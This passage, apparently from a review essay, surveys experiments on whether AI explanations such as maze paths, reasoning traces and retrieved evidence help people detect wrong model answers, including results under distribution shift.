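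The second study is the best evidence that the cost of checking matters. A new group of 170 people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information as the highlighted line but take much longer to check against the maze. People accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlights, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. (The highlight group came from the first study, so the researchers did not assign people to the two formats at random.)

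In a third, exploratory study, the part of the path beyond a wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system can only colour the path this way if it can already detect that its answer is wrong, and people may simply have learned in training that blue meant wrong.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned more money. The fourth study paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The AI was wrong slightly more often in this study, on a quarter of the mazes, so checking every suggestion could earn at most an extra 0.25 cents per maze on average at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one. In the fifth study, people gave up part of their possible bonus to get a highlighted path, and would pay about 19 credits (only about two cents) more for it than for written directions.

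### Whether people look

An explanation that people could check doesn't help if they don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data from 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. Three-quarters of them also saw which facts had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights, a bar chart or a text.

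In one of the explanations, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers now consider this a badly designed test of whether people took the task seriously, because the instruction came with the easiest case, on which the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer. But people also spent under five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases, and about half as long when it agreed with them as when it didn't.

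That is a sensible way to save effort, but it means people read the explanation least carefully when they have made the same mistake as the model. The explanation may then be the only thing on screen that could reveal the mistake.

Reading for longer did not clearly help either. People spent about four times as long on their second answer when they had a text explanation as when they had none, and were more likely to change their minds. But among those with no previous experience of AI, the text persuaded people to switch in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. A list of influential facts gave them little to check the prediction against, so the extra attention mostly made them easier to persuade. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort therefore covers only part of the problem. Making an explanation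 easier to read is useful if reading it can show whether the answer is right.

### Proof and suspicion

Fok and Weld agree with Chen, Feng and colleagues that people need task knowledge to find a model's errors, but the two groups disagree about how often noticing a suspicious reason is enough. On the intuition account, someone who sees that a model relied on an irrelevant fact can distrust its prediction. Fok and Weld accept that this works for glaring faults, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think such faults are rarely visible.

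They give two reasons. First, models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. In their example, a film review praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. A model that calls the review positive can highlight this real praise, and only someone who reads to the end will see the error. Second, a model may give a bad reason for a correct answer. A person who objects to the reason may then reject the answer, and even a more cautious person has to solve the problem from scratch.

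The maze experiments fit this distinction less neatly than Fok and Weld acknowledge. A valid path proves that an exit is right, but the main result concerned wrong suggestions, where the path went through a wall. A broken path only gives people reason to doubt the exit, because the model might have picked the right exit and drawn a bad route to it. People in the experiments could safely treat broken paths as proof of error because Vasconcelos and colleagues showed them only with wrong exits. With a real model, some broken paths would lead to right exits, and people would have to solve the maze themselves to know whether the exit was right.

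Outside mazes, too, explanations have helped people reject wrong answers just by making them suspicious. In the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, people usually overruled a wrong prediction of a stranger's income when they saw that the model had also misjudged both similar cases, although they couldn't verify the income that way. Fok and Weld cite this study as one of the exceptions in which explanations reveal serious enough errors, so the disagreement seems to be about how often this happens. The value of suspicion depends on how often the model's mistakes have odd-looking reasons, which doesn't matter when an explanation proves that the answer is right.

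For some tasks, no explanation can prove the answer. Two borrowers may submit identical loan applications, yet one repays and the other defaults. If 70% of such borrowers repay, predicting repayment every time is the best anyone can do from the application, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. An explanation could help a loan officer see that repayment is more likely, but not whether this borrower will repay. The bail and income tasks in much of the early research have the same limit, so their poor results are weak evidence about explanations for questions with checkable answers.

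### Faithful explanations and persuasive ones

Researchers often require explanations to be faithful to what the model did. Fok and Weld argue that this matters little for a single decision. If a model guessed a maze's exit and found a path to it afterwards, the path would misrepresent the model's reasoning but still prove the answer correct. The thousands of weights in a large linear model are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could use them to check a prediction. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a model's strengths over time.

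This argument works when the explanation proves the answer. Otherwise, people tend to treat the explanation as evidence that the model reasoned well. An explanation written afterwards to justify the answer can give that impression whether or not the model did.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested participants, most of whom could not solve the exam problems themselves. Another language model wrote the arguments for and against each answer after the first model had given it, so they did not show how the first model had reached it. The last column below gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust.

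| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

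These figures fit poorly with the researchers' conclusion that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgment. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 decisions, so the gap between any two figures in the "Difference" column has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, and the ranking could easily be due to chance.

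People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning trace. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The researchers note that most answers with traces people found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

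The traces came from DeepSeek R1, which newer models have long since surpassed. A current model would get more of these problems right, and its remaining mistakes might be harder for readers to spot.

### Evidence without a verdict

Factual questions are more like mazes than bail decisions are, because a source can settle them. If a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a supporting sentence from a reliable encyclopedia, the reader needs no further evidence. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, studied this with over 500 participants, who decided whether to accept a system's answers to general-knowledge questions. Some heard the system's output, as with a voice assistant, and others read it on a screen. The explanation was a retrieved paragraph, a single retrieved sentence, or a human-written summary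 of the evidence.

These explanations helped people both on screen and by voice, so Fok and Weld count the study among the successes. But even though people could check the answers, the explanations could also mislead them into accepting wrong ones. A passage may mention the right person and a plausible date without answering the question, and people who see an apparent source may not read it closely enough to notice.

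*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated evidence from persuasion. Online participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people.

The researchers therefore gave people only the sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. On these 280 sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. Groups of about 72 people each then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

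Only the group that saw search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than people without help (*p* = 0.023). When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached about 86% when the fact-checker was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, which offset the gain.

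So people did best when they had something to check and no verdict to defer to. This isn't strictly a benefit of explanations, because that group never saw a verdict to explain. In the groups that did see one, adding evidence and reasoning did not detectably improve overall accuracy. Presenting two opposing cases, which helped in the experiment on illegal posts, left people here about as accurate as they were without help, regardless of the fact-checker's verdict.

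Jain and colleagues combined the fact-checker's confident verdicts with people's judgments of the rest. The combined accuracy was 91.3% when people saw the fact-checker's evidence and 89.3% when they worked without help. Part of this two-point gain may come from practice, since the assisted judgments were collected later and earlier participants could return. In a still later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% with practised people working without help. By then the evidence no longer made a detectable difference (*p* = 0.647), and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate (*p* = 0.004). As people got better at finding sources themselves, the fact-checker's evidence presumably saved them less work.

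The room for improvement may also be small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so choosing perfectly between their answers could raise accuracy by no more than 8.9 points over the AI alone. Combining their judgments raised it by just 0.4 points. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that a team needs both different errors and a way to exploit them. Showing people evidence could in principle add more than 8.9 points, because they may then get right some items that both they and the AI would otherwise have got wrong.

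### What shift does to a check

The rule for checking a path through a maze is the same wherever the maze came from. A model trained on small mazes may draw more paths through walls when it has to solve large ones, but people can still use that rule to check them. Checking takes longer on a larger maze, but solving the maze takes even longer.

The formula from the Avery and Blake example shows how shift should affect the benefit of explanations that allow these checks. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time on a task with many possible answers. Without explanations, their best strategy is to always rely on whichever is more accurate, themselves or the model. With a perfect check, they can accept the model's right answers and work out the rest themselves.

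| Model's accuracy | Best without explanations | With a perfect check | Explanation benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 21 points |
| 50% | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 10% | 70% | 73% | 3 points |

A shift that lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 70% triples the benefit. If accuracy falls further, the benefit shrinks because the model gives fewer right answers. Explanations help most when the person and the model are about equally accurate. The calculation assumes that the shift doesn't make the task harder for people, but it did in the recidivism experiment by Liu and colleagues.

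Checking an answer against a source is nearly as robust, except when the source is out of date. A quotation from a reliable source can support a claim on a subject missing from the model's training data. But if a minister resigned this morning, yesterday's news report will still support the claim that the minister is in office. This is another case of concept shift, which here affects the evidence as well as the model.

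Rules of thumb are the least reliable, because people often learn them from the same kind of past cases as the model. A judge who has mostly seen older defendants may also have learned to treat a short record as a good sign, and so find the bail model's reason for releasing the 19-year-old sensible. Similar cases could also fail to warn the judge, because the nearest defendants in the training data might all be over 25 and the model might have judged every one of them correctly.
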